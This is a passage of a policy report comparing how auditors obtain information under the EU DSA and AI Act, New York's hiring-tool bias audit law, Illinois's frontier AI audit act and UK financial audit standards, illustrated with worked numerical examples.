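TikTok's first auditor, KPMG, had reached no conclusion on those risk duties. EY reached none on them for Facebook either, or on many of Facebook's other duties. The stated reason was that the Commission was investigating and might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Yet EY said Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work. The regulator had the missing information, so EY could not have obtained it through any duty placed on the platform.

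The European Contact Group, an industry group of audit firms, had advised its members not to give conclusions in many such cases. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for leaving out these conclusions, since it requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for investigations. The auditors' reason would also apply to every audit, because someone else might always hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. An auditor could give a conclusion based on what it examined and add that the Commission might know more.

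FTI did roughly this when it audited X in 2024. Its report, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), states that it does not prejudge any official proceedings. FTI found that X had not met its risk duties, although the Commission was already investigating whether X had met them. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

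When FTI lacked sufficient evidence, it sometimes reached no conclusion instead of a negative one. It could not gather enough evidence to tell whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly, so it reached no conclusion on that duty. It also reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessments, because it could not verify that they existed. These choices are defensible, but X benefited from its poor record-keeping, since "no conclusion" looks better than "negative".

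X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry group. Of the 19 services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The law allows this, and Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require periodic changes to protect independence. X chose its own auditor and could have predicted that BDO would say less about the points under investigation, but the timing does not prove why it switched.

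*X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) covers 75 requirements that applied to X. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. For another 14, X had no occasion to use its procedures during the year, so BDO checked only their design. BDO gave no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. About a third of the requirements therefore received a partial check or none.

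BDO called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)", and said it would have been positive with comments if not for those ten gaps. Under the Commission's rules, an overall opinion is negative when at least one conclusion is negative, but BDO had reached no negative conclusions. EY faced much the same situation at Facebook and gave no overall opinion. A reader comparing the two results would think X had done worse than Facebook, when the main difference was how the auditors labelled their gaps.

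### Who decides what counts as compliance

Many words in the DSA need interpretation. For example, it requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, without defining the word. Under the Commission's rules, auditors are to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on what the law means, and Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook report where EY questioned Meta's interpretation.

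Even an auditor with full access can miss a weakness. Facebook and Instagram must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that the platforms did not save this choice, so users had to make it again. EY's audit did not raise the problem, and Holznagel suggests that EY never worked out what a real choice would require.

The platforms' benchmarks are still worth publishing. Facebook disclosed that it counts seven violations in a year as "frequent", after which it blocks the user within a region for 24 hours. Readers who think this far too lenient can now dispute a specific threshold. A guideline that called for benchmarks would have the same benefit, provided auditors were free to reject them.

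The audit firm KPMG says the risk duties are broad and open to subjective interpretation, and asks for more guidance. It also found that audit reports were inconsistent in disclosing testing methods. Some auditors tested a platform's internal controls, others tested the outcomes directly, and the choice varied from duty to duty. This makes it hard to tell whether two platforms that received the same audit conclusion faced equally demanding tests.

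This may partly reflect the difficulty of starting a new kind of audit, as the rules were barely a year old when the first reports came out. The public can now read hundreds of the auditors' conclusions, including many unfavourable to the client who paid for the audit, while most voluntary arrangements have produced nothing comparable. But nobody has compared these audits with similar ones done without a right of access, so it is unclear how many faults the right helped auditors find.

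### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients. Before selling one, the developer must show that it meets these requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In some cases the developer must have this checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

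Annex VII of the Act lets the notified body go further into a system as the need arises:

1. It examines the developer's technical documentation.
2. Where relevant to its work, it receives full access to the data the developer used to train and test the system, if necessary by remote connection.
3. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
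4. It can inspect the model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary, other reasonable means have proved insufficient and it gives reasons for the request.

Outside testers of frontier models usually get access in almost the reverse order, since they can often query a model for weeks without seeing any training data. The Act's order makes sense for many faults. If the hiring tool learned from biased past decisions, auditors may find this sooner in the data than in the parameters.

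The Act also addresses selective disclosure. A company that gives a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The developer that ran ten tests and sent only the seven good results would risk this fine if the notified body had asked for all of them. Because the fine applies to replies to requests, it does not help an assessor who did not think to ask for the full results.

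Few systems will go through this process. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and only one, biometrics, can involve a notified body. This area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. Even for these systems, a developer that fully applies recognised European standards can assess itself. In the other seven areas, which include employment, education and access to public services, developers always assess themselves.

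The software company that sells the hiring tool would therefore check its own work. The supermarket would be entitled to instructions explaining what the tool is for and how accurate it is, but its auditor would have no right to the training data or the test results. Public authorities can demand documents and data from the company when they investigate, and in some cases its source code, but they do not have to share this material with a private auditor.

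The largest group of products that notified bodies will assess already needs outside approval under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. For example, the body that certifies software for reading medical scans in the EU will also have the right under the Act to access data and, as a last resort, the model.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, move the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For at least another year, there will be no evidence of how well the Act's most detailed rights for assessors work.

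### The code of practice for advanced models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, test them against attack, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as help with building weapons or loss of human control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. It does not require developers to use an outside evaluator.

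The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills in much of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to more outside scrutiny than the Act itself demands:

- Qualified independent evaluators should test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests.
- They should receive adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk, this may include the model's internal activity, a version with few safeguards, and details of its training data and past test results.
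- The company should not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without their permission.
- After release, the company should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for further research, and should not retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly.
- The company's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should include the available outside reports, or explain why it used no independent evaluator.

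Charnock and colleagues fairly criticize the Code for not specifying appropriate access, since the word "adequate" leaves the decision largely to the company. Evaluators can still cite the Code's examples. The example for time is at least 20 working days, or four weeks. METR's work on GPT-5 would meet that figure, but its three weeks with o3 and Apollo's less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 would fall short. The figure is an illustration, however, and the Code does not guarantee four weeks to every outside evaluator.

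A company can also skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can do the same if it searched early, including through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Skilled evaluators are so scarce that this second exception could realistically apply. A company could also use it by setting its requirements so high that nobody could meet them, so it matters that the company must explain to the AI Office why there was no outside evaluation.

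Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the full Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### Why signing has legal consequences

Like the guidelines planned in the UK, the Code is voluntary, and breaking one of its promises is not in itself an offence. Its influence comes from the Act, which imposes legal duties on developers and lets them rely on the Code to show that they meet those duties, at least until European standards replace it. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission judges whether it has.

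Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties had already applied for a year, but the AI Office had said it would work with signatories still putting the Code into practice. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

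Suppose two companies each release a powerful model without outside testing, and only the first has signed the Code. The Commission can ask the first company which exception it relied on and, if none applies, why its evaluations still satisfied the Act. The second can argue that the Act allows internal testing and that its own tests were thorough. It may be right, but it has to make that case from the beginning, to a regulator that can inspect the model.

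Signing is attractive under this arrangement mainly because companies learn in advance what the regulator is likely to accept. The arrangement also limits what evaluators gain, since METR or Apollo cannot use the Code to sue a signatory for more time or demand its training data. They can complain to the AI Office, which decides whether to pursue the matter.

Many of the companies that signed the Code would probably have used outside evaluators anyway, as several did before 2025. The Code's effect will be easier to see when a signatory wants to release a model quickly and an evaluator asks for two more weeks. A British guideline would leave that decision to the company. Under the Code, the company may still refuse, but it has to consider how the refusal will look to a regulator that will read about it in a report and can fine the company.

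## American laws that require AI audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. The city's law requires employers to hire an auditor but does not require the companies that build the tools to give that auditor anything. The Illinois law requires the developer to hire the auditor and gives the auditor a right to the developer's records.

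### New York's bias audit

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning to score, rank or classify people for a job or promotion, if the result "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city department that enforces the law, told the city council that employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if it has been audited for bias within the past year. The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

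The city's guidance states that the vendor that built the tool is "not responsible for a bias audit of the tool", though it may commission one. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's powers, since vendors are often based elsewhere. If the supermarket chain opened shops in New York, it would have to commission an audit of a tool it did not build, and the software company would have no duty under the law to help.

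The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, the measure Fairly used in Singapore's pilot. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

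For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss what happens at the employer's own cut-off, as in this invented example:

| Result | Men (100 applicants) | Women (100 applicants) | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Score high enough for an interview | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

The law requires only the first row. An auditor may also report the second row, but to do so needs to know the cut-off and the scores near it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

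### Real, pooled and invented data

Auditors normally use historical data (records of real applicants). They may use test data instead if too little historical data is available for a statistically significant audit, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from. Because the rule depends on what data is available, a vendor's refusal to share its records might arguably allow the employer to use an audit based on test data.

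For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. Some audits with test data used scores from a random number generator, and in others the test data gave every group the same selection rate, so applicants cannot learn from these results how the tool treats real people.

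The law also lets employers that use the same tool pool their historical data, as long as each employer relying on the audit contributes some. Pooling makes it easier to get a large sample, but it can hide one employer's results. Suppose the supermarket's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. If other employers add data on 4,900 men and 4,900 women, and half of each group advances, the pooled ratio is 0.99. The supermarket could publish that figure as its own bias audit. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit was its own.

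Missing information about applicants causes further uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or ethnicity the auditor did not know. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, while another 20 applicants do not state their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.9. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.75 if none of them advanced (37.5% divided by 50%), and women would have done better than men if all of them advanced.

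Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

### What auditors said about access

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles to clients complying" and said they had to be aggressive to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access to data they needed. Clients could prevent this by negotiating audit rights before they buy.

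Some clients also limited what they shared. One interviewee described clients who were "frugal" with their data at first but gave full access when early results suggested a problem. A client whose partial data looks good, however, has less reason to share the rest. Another auditor said the city gave so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

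Other clients had never collected information on sex or ethnicity, and some wrongly concluded that this meant their tools could not be biased. The rules forbid auditors from guessing these characteristics, but interviewees said the practice continued. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

These interviews are good evidence that access problems existed, but they do not show how common the problems were or how many biased tools auditors missed because of them. The required calculation also needs little information. *Access Denied* (2025) describes an arrangement in which an auditor receives only a table of results for each group, and cannot query the model or see the data it used. The auditor could calculate impact ratios from such a table, but could not check whether the client had counted correctly or left people out. Poor access may therefore have made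 New York's audits less reliable more often than it prevented them.

### How few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13; 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

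The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have used one that the law does not cover. The law applies if an employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor, relies on it alone or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so one employer may need an audit while another using the same tool does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

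Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. Their sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the law had been in force for only a few months. However, the later search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue.

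Employers also had a reason to hide unfavourable audits. A low impact ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the fine for publishing nothing. At $1,500 a day, that fine would be at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before Wright and colleagues began their search, but the researchers could not establish why.

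Published results may therefore make the tools look better than they are. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of the audits they examined. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios, but the second shows that employers did publish some unfavourable figures.

### The state's review of enforcement

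In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

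*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology vendor, reports that city officials found one problem when they checked 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to complain reached the right place. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were following the law, particularly as applicants often did not know that a tool had assessed them.

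New York State's review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144 covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits that the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

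### Which failures better access would fix

An information-sharing guideline would have helped with only some of the law's problems:

| Problem | Main cause | What better access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors work with partial or invented data | Missing information: vendors and clients withhold records | Replace much of it with real records |
| Auditors do not know applicants' sex or ethnicity | Missing information: nobody collected it | Little, unless employers start collecting it |
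| The required figures miss bias at the employer's cut-off | Narrow scope | Let an auditor look further, but not require it |
| Employers decide that their tool is exempt | Employer discretion | Nothing |
| Employers keep unfavourable audits private | Weak enforcement and fear of lawsuits | Nothing, and more revealing audits may increase the temptation |
| The city overlooks violations | Weak enforcement | Nothing; a public register of audits would help more |

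A hypothetical example shows why enforcement matters. Suppose 1,000 employers each use one tool the law covers, and 100 of these tools are biased. If only 5% of employers commission an audit, and auditors detect 40% of the biased tools they examine, the audits would find two. If better access raised the detection rate to 70%, they would find three or four. If half of employers commissioned audits, auditors would find 20 biased tools with the original access and 35 with better access. A binding duty to commission audits can make a guideline far more useful, but only if employers comply.

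### What auditors will examine in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, avoids New York's problem with vendors because the developer is the auditor's client. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds leave developers much less room to decide that they are exempt than New York's employers have. Each large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

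The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the section of the Act that requires a safety framework, a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These risks include a model helping to build weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection of unreleased models and risks from using models inside the company. The developer must follow its own framework and publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments.

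The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed.

But the developer writes the framework that the auditor will use. If the developer promises a "prompt" review of every safety alert instead of a review within 24 hours, it has no fixed deadline to miss. Auditors can criticise weak controls, but the Act does not require them to decide whether the framework makes the model safe enough. The required audit also does not directly cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections.

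### What access the developer must give

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. This puts the auditor in a stronger position than auditors in New York, and it is a more definite promise than the White House accord's. However, the Act does not expressly mention interviewing staff, querying a model or inspecting its parameters. An auditor could argue that it needs to do these things, but the Act refers to "materials" and does not name anyone to settle a disagreement quickly.

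Suppose a developer promised to review every alert within 24 hours but was late with 100 of the 2,000 it received last year. It could accurately report that the average review took nine hours without revealing that it had broken its promise. If the auditor could choose 60 alerts at random from the full log, it would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one late review. The log seems reasonably necessary for this audit, but a developer might offer only the average and argue that it was enough.

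The Act also lets developers protect sensitive information by restricting note-taking and copying, requiring confidentiality, and making the auditor read documents on the premises. These limits could prevent leaks, but an auditor that is not allowed to keep notes will struggle to compare this year's evidence with last year's, or to defend its conclusions if the developer disputes them.

### Independence and publication

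Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and must disclose conflicts of interest among the people involved. The developer still chooses the auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", require developers to change auditors periodically, or expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped design.

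Finding suitable auditors may be difficult. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Act describes a profession that does not yet exist. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of confidential information after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which gives companies and auditors more time to agree on the details.

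Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

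The auditor therefore sees more than the officials who enforce the law. The Act lets officials request the report, but only with the same redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. This would preserve evidence for a later investigation, but the Act gives the auditor no formal way to challenge a redaction when the report comes out.

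### Penalties for withholding information

A developer that fails to have the audit done, publish a required document or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, while a fine under the EU's Digital Services Act could reach 6%, or $30 million.

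The Act does not list refusing information to an auditor as a separate violation. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not meet the law's audit requirement. This seems a reasonable reading, but no court has considered it. The argument would be easiest to make against a developer that refused nearly everything, and harder against one that withheld only one log.

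The Act also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could help limit selective disclosure. A developer that ran ten tests, gave the auditor only the seven favourable results and claimed they were the complete set would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether handing over the seven without comment would also break it. An auditor can reduce the doubt by asking the developer to confirm in writing that the set is complete.

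### What a guideline could settle before 2028

The Act does not direct any agency to write detailed rules for these audits. Developers and auditors could use the year before the duty begins to agree on a guideline covering the points that the Illinois General Assembly left open:

| Subject | What the Act provides | What a guideline could add |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Materials that are "reasonably necessary" | A list for each of the ten framework topics, with full logs where the auditor needs to sample |
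| Models and staff | No express right to either | Test accounts, and interviews with staff the auditor chooses |
| Timing | One audit a year | A date for the first records and ten working days to answer later requests |
| Notes | Developer may restrict them | Notes stay on a secure company computer, where the auditor can consult them until the next audit |
| Refusals | Auditor describes what it reviewed | Auditor also lists what it requested but did not receive, and the developer leaves the list unredacted |
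| Disputes | No special procedure | A mediator whom both sides choose before the audit starts |

Such a guideline could gain some legal weight because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If most auditors adopted it, the attorney general could cite it when arguing that a much weaker audit did not meet the Act's requirements. But a guideline written mainly by developers could make weak audits easier to defend if courts accepted its low requirements as normal practice.

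The Illinois Act also lets state officials recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer could then choose to follow the federal document instead, and breaking its terms would violate the Act. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become enforceable against developers that chose to follow it.

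### Other states and the federal draft

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois, California and New York State all require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but only Illinois requires an independent audit. Outside frontier AI, the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that South Carolina's law on age-appropriate design requires third-party audits.

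California has begun to regulate auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two measures the state enacted in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. These measures could improve auditors' skills and conduct, but a registered auditor would still need a developer to grant it access. The working groups could help by including terms of access in their standards. Virginia has so far ordered only a study, which will recommend how to license auditors and could lead to a bill in early 2027.

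A federal proposal would ask auditors for a broader judgment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have licensed organisations check whether a developer had followed the law and whether its framework was adequate. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. Besides compliance records, an auditor would need evidence about the model's abilities, how people use it and how well its safeguards work.

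The draft would also give audit reports to a federal centre, which could use them to develop guidelines. This would let later auditors learn from earlier ones, which was difficult in New York because it had no central collection of audits. Another section, on the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models, could displace the Illinois audit. But the draft had no bill number in June, and Congress was at an impasse in the autumn, so the first Illinois audits are still due in 2028.

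## What financial auditing and industry codes show about access to information

Laws on AI audits are too recent to show how much auditors gain from a right to information, so the better evidence comes from older fields. British company auditors have long had such a right, and their standards set out what to do when a client refuses to provide it. Researchers have run a large experiment to test the effect of who chooses and pays auditors, and tracked whether companies that sign voluntary codes behave better than those that don't.

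### Access as a condition of taking the job

Company auditors settle what information they can access before they start work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, sets the rules in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 210* (2022). Management must agree to provide all the information it knows to be relevant to the accounts, anything else the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to the staff the auditor needs to question. If management won't agree, the auditor must turn down the job unless the law requires it to accept. The auditor must also decline if the client proposes limits that would prevent it from giving an opinion.

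The duty to provide everything relevant covers documents the auditor has never heard of. Under this wording, the developer that ran ten bias tests and sent only seven results would have broken its agreement, even if the auditor had not known to ask for the other three. An AI guideline could easily copy this wording, but the auditor would still need some way to find out about the missing tests.

The duty to refuse an engagement with restricted access works because every company auditor follows the same standard, so if one refuses, its rivals should too. An AI assurance firm that insisted on full access might lose the work to a less demanding competitor. The UK's planned certification or registration of assurance professionals could prevent this by making the same refusal a condition of registration.

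Clients also can't easily avoid an awkward request by asking for a lower level of assurance. Under the standard, an auditor may not agree to such a change partway through without a reasonable justification, and wanting to avoid a bad opinion doesn't count. In AI assurance, no general rule stops a client from turning an unfinished audit into a "review" and publishing that instead.

### What company law adds

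Company auditors also have a legal right to see a company's books at any time, under the *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006). They can demand explanations from directors, employees, UK subsidiaries and anyone who holds the books, and from anyone who held these positions during the period in question. An auditor may ask for whatever "he thinks necessary", which is a stronger right than the one to "reasonably necessary" materials in the Illinois law on frontier AI.

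Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially misleading answer risks up to two years in prison. Failing to answer promptly carries only a fine of up to £1,000, and there is a defence if answering was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court to order compliance. People may withhold material covered by legal privilege, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, but the Act makes no exception for commercial secrets.

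These rights would not solve the supermarket's problem, because they cover the client's own books when an outsider holds them, but not a supplier's separate records. An AI audit law with the same scope would make the software company hand over the applicants' records it stores for the supermarket, but not the data it used to train the model. For subsidiaries abroad, the Act requires the parent company to take all reasonable steps to obtain what the auditor needs. An AI guideline could ask deployers to make a similar effort with their suppliers.

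Prosecutors seem to make little use of the offences. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, a 2021 opinion article published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, criticises the lack of enforcement and blames weak penalties. It notes that American regulators do pursue managers who mislead auditors. But a lack of court cases could also mean that most companies comply, and the article gives no figures to show which explanation is right.

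The article also objects to a rule that stops prosecutors from using most answers to an auditor against the person who gave them. The rule doesn't apply to prosecutions for misleading the auditor, so it protects liars less than the article suggests, and it may encourage honest employees to talk. A voluntary AI guideline could not offer this protection, even though fear of liability is one reason developers withhold information.

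### A client that refuses to show a contract

Suppose a furniture manufacturer reports an annual profit of £3 million. In the last week of its financial year, it recorded a £2 million sale to a retail chain, for furniture that cost £1.5 million to make. If the contract lets the retailer return whatever it does not sell, the company may have recorded the sale too early, and its profit might be only £2.5 million. Auditors often treat an error of about 5% of profit, here £150,000, as large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. The possible error is £500,000, so the auditor asks to see the contract.

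The finance director replies that the terms are confidential and offers a one-page summary. The auditor then follows the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705* (2016), which the regulator updated in September 2025:

1. It asks management to lift the restriction, pointing to the agreement they signed and to its rights under the Act.
2. When the finance director still refuses, it takes the matter to the board.
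3. It looks for the same evidence elsewhere. It could ask the retailer to confirm the terms, or check whether furniture came back after the year ended. If this produced enough evidence, the missing contract would no longer count as a scope limitation. But the finance director forbids the auditor to contact the retailer, and two months without returns prove little.
4. It considers what the refusal implies about the risk of fraud and whether to keep the client.

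Before signing its report, the auditor also needs a letter from the directors. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), which the regulator has since revised, requires the auditor to ask them to confirm in writing that they have provided all relevant information and access. The furniture company's directors cannot honestly confirm this. If they refuse to confirm it, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, meaning it declines to say whether the accounts are right. The directors instead sign a letter that names the contract as the one exception.

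The letter cannot replace the contract, because the standard does not accept such statements as sufficient evidence on their own. But it requires the directors to state whether they have withheld anything, which can prompt them to check more carefully. Asking a developer to confirm in writing that it has disclosed every bias test could have the same effect. The ICAEW article criticises the standard letter as too general, so an AI equivalent should name the tests, logs and versions it covers.

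The auditor then chooses an opinion according to how much of the accounts the problem could affect:

| What the auditor knows | The problem matters but affects a limited part of the accounts | The problem could undermine the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | The auditor resigns if it can, or disclaims an opinion |

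One contract affects sales, stock and a few related figures, so the auditor qualifies its opinion. If the contract had accounted for most of the company's sales, it would probably have had to resign or disclaim. ICAEW's *Limitation on the Scope of the Audit* (2021) gives model wording for cases like this. An adapted version might read:

> The company recorded sales of £2 million under a contract that the directors did not show us. They also did not allow us to ask the customer about the contract's terms. We could not determine whether the company should have recorded these sales this year. In our opinion, except for the possible effects of this matter, the accounts give a true and fair view.

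The Act also requires the auditor to state in its report that it did not obtain all the information it needed. The company files the report with its accounts on a public register, where its bank and suppliers can read it. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so an unresolved gap can lead to qualified opinions in the following two years as well.

### What AI auditors could borrow

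AI auditors could adopt the same types of opinion without a new law. If the software company withheld its change log, the supermarket's auditor might give a qualified conclusion. If the company withheld so much information that the auditor could not assess bias at all, the auditor would disclaim an opinion. An accountant who disclaims an opinion on the whole accounts is not allowed to approve one part of them in the same report, because readers might take the partial approval as reassurance. The same rule would stop an AI auditor who could not assess a hiring tool from declaring its paperwork satisfactory in the same report.

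A qualified opinion is milder than an adverse inference, but it can still hurt the company because lenders may ask questions or charge more. Buyers of AI have not yet learned to react this way, so a mild phrase such as "except for" may mean little to them.

A more serious difference is that the furniture company, like most larger British companies, must have its accounts audited and file the auditor's report. The supermarket can cancel its audit or withhold the report, as some employers in New York did. Accounting law also requires companies to keep adequate records, whereas many AI developers have no general duty to keep the logs an auditor wants.

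We also cannot tell how much the legal rights improve company audits. All companies audited under the Act face the same rules, so there is no comparison group. Comparing audits before and after the Act would not help either, because, according to its explanatory notes, *Companies Act 2006, Sections 498 to 502* (2006) restated existing law.

### When inspectors can check the auditor

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, inspects both American and foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some governments refused to let its inspectors in, citing national sovereignty. This gave researchers a better comparison, between US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect and those whose auditors it could not.

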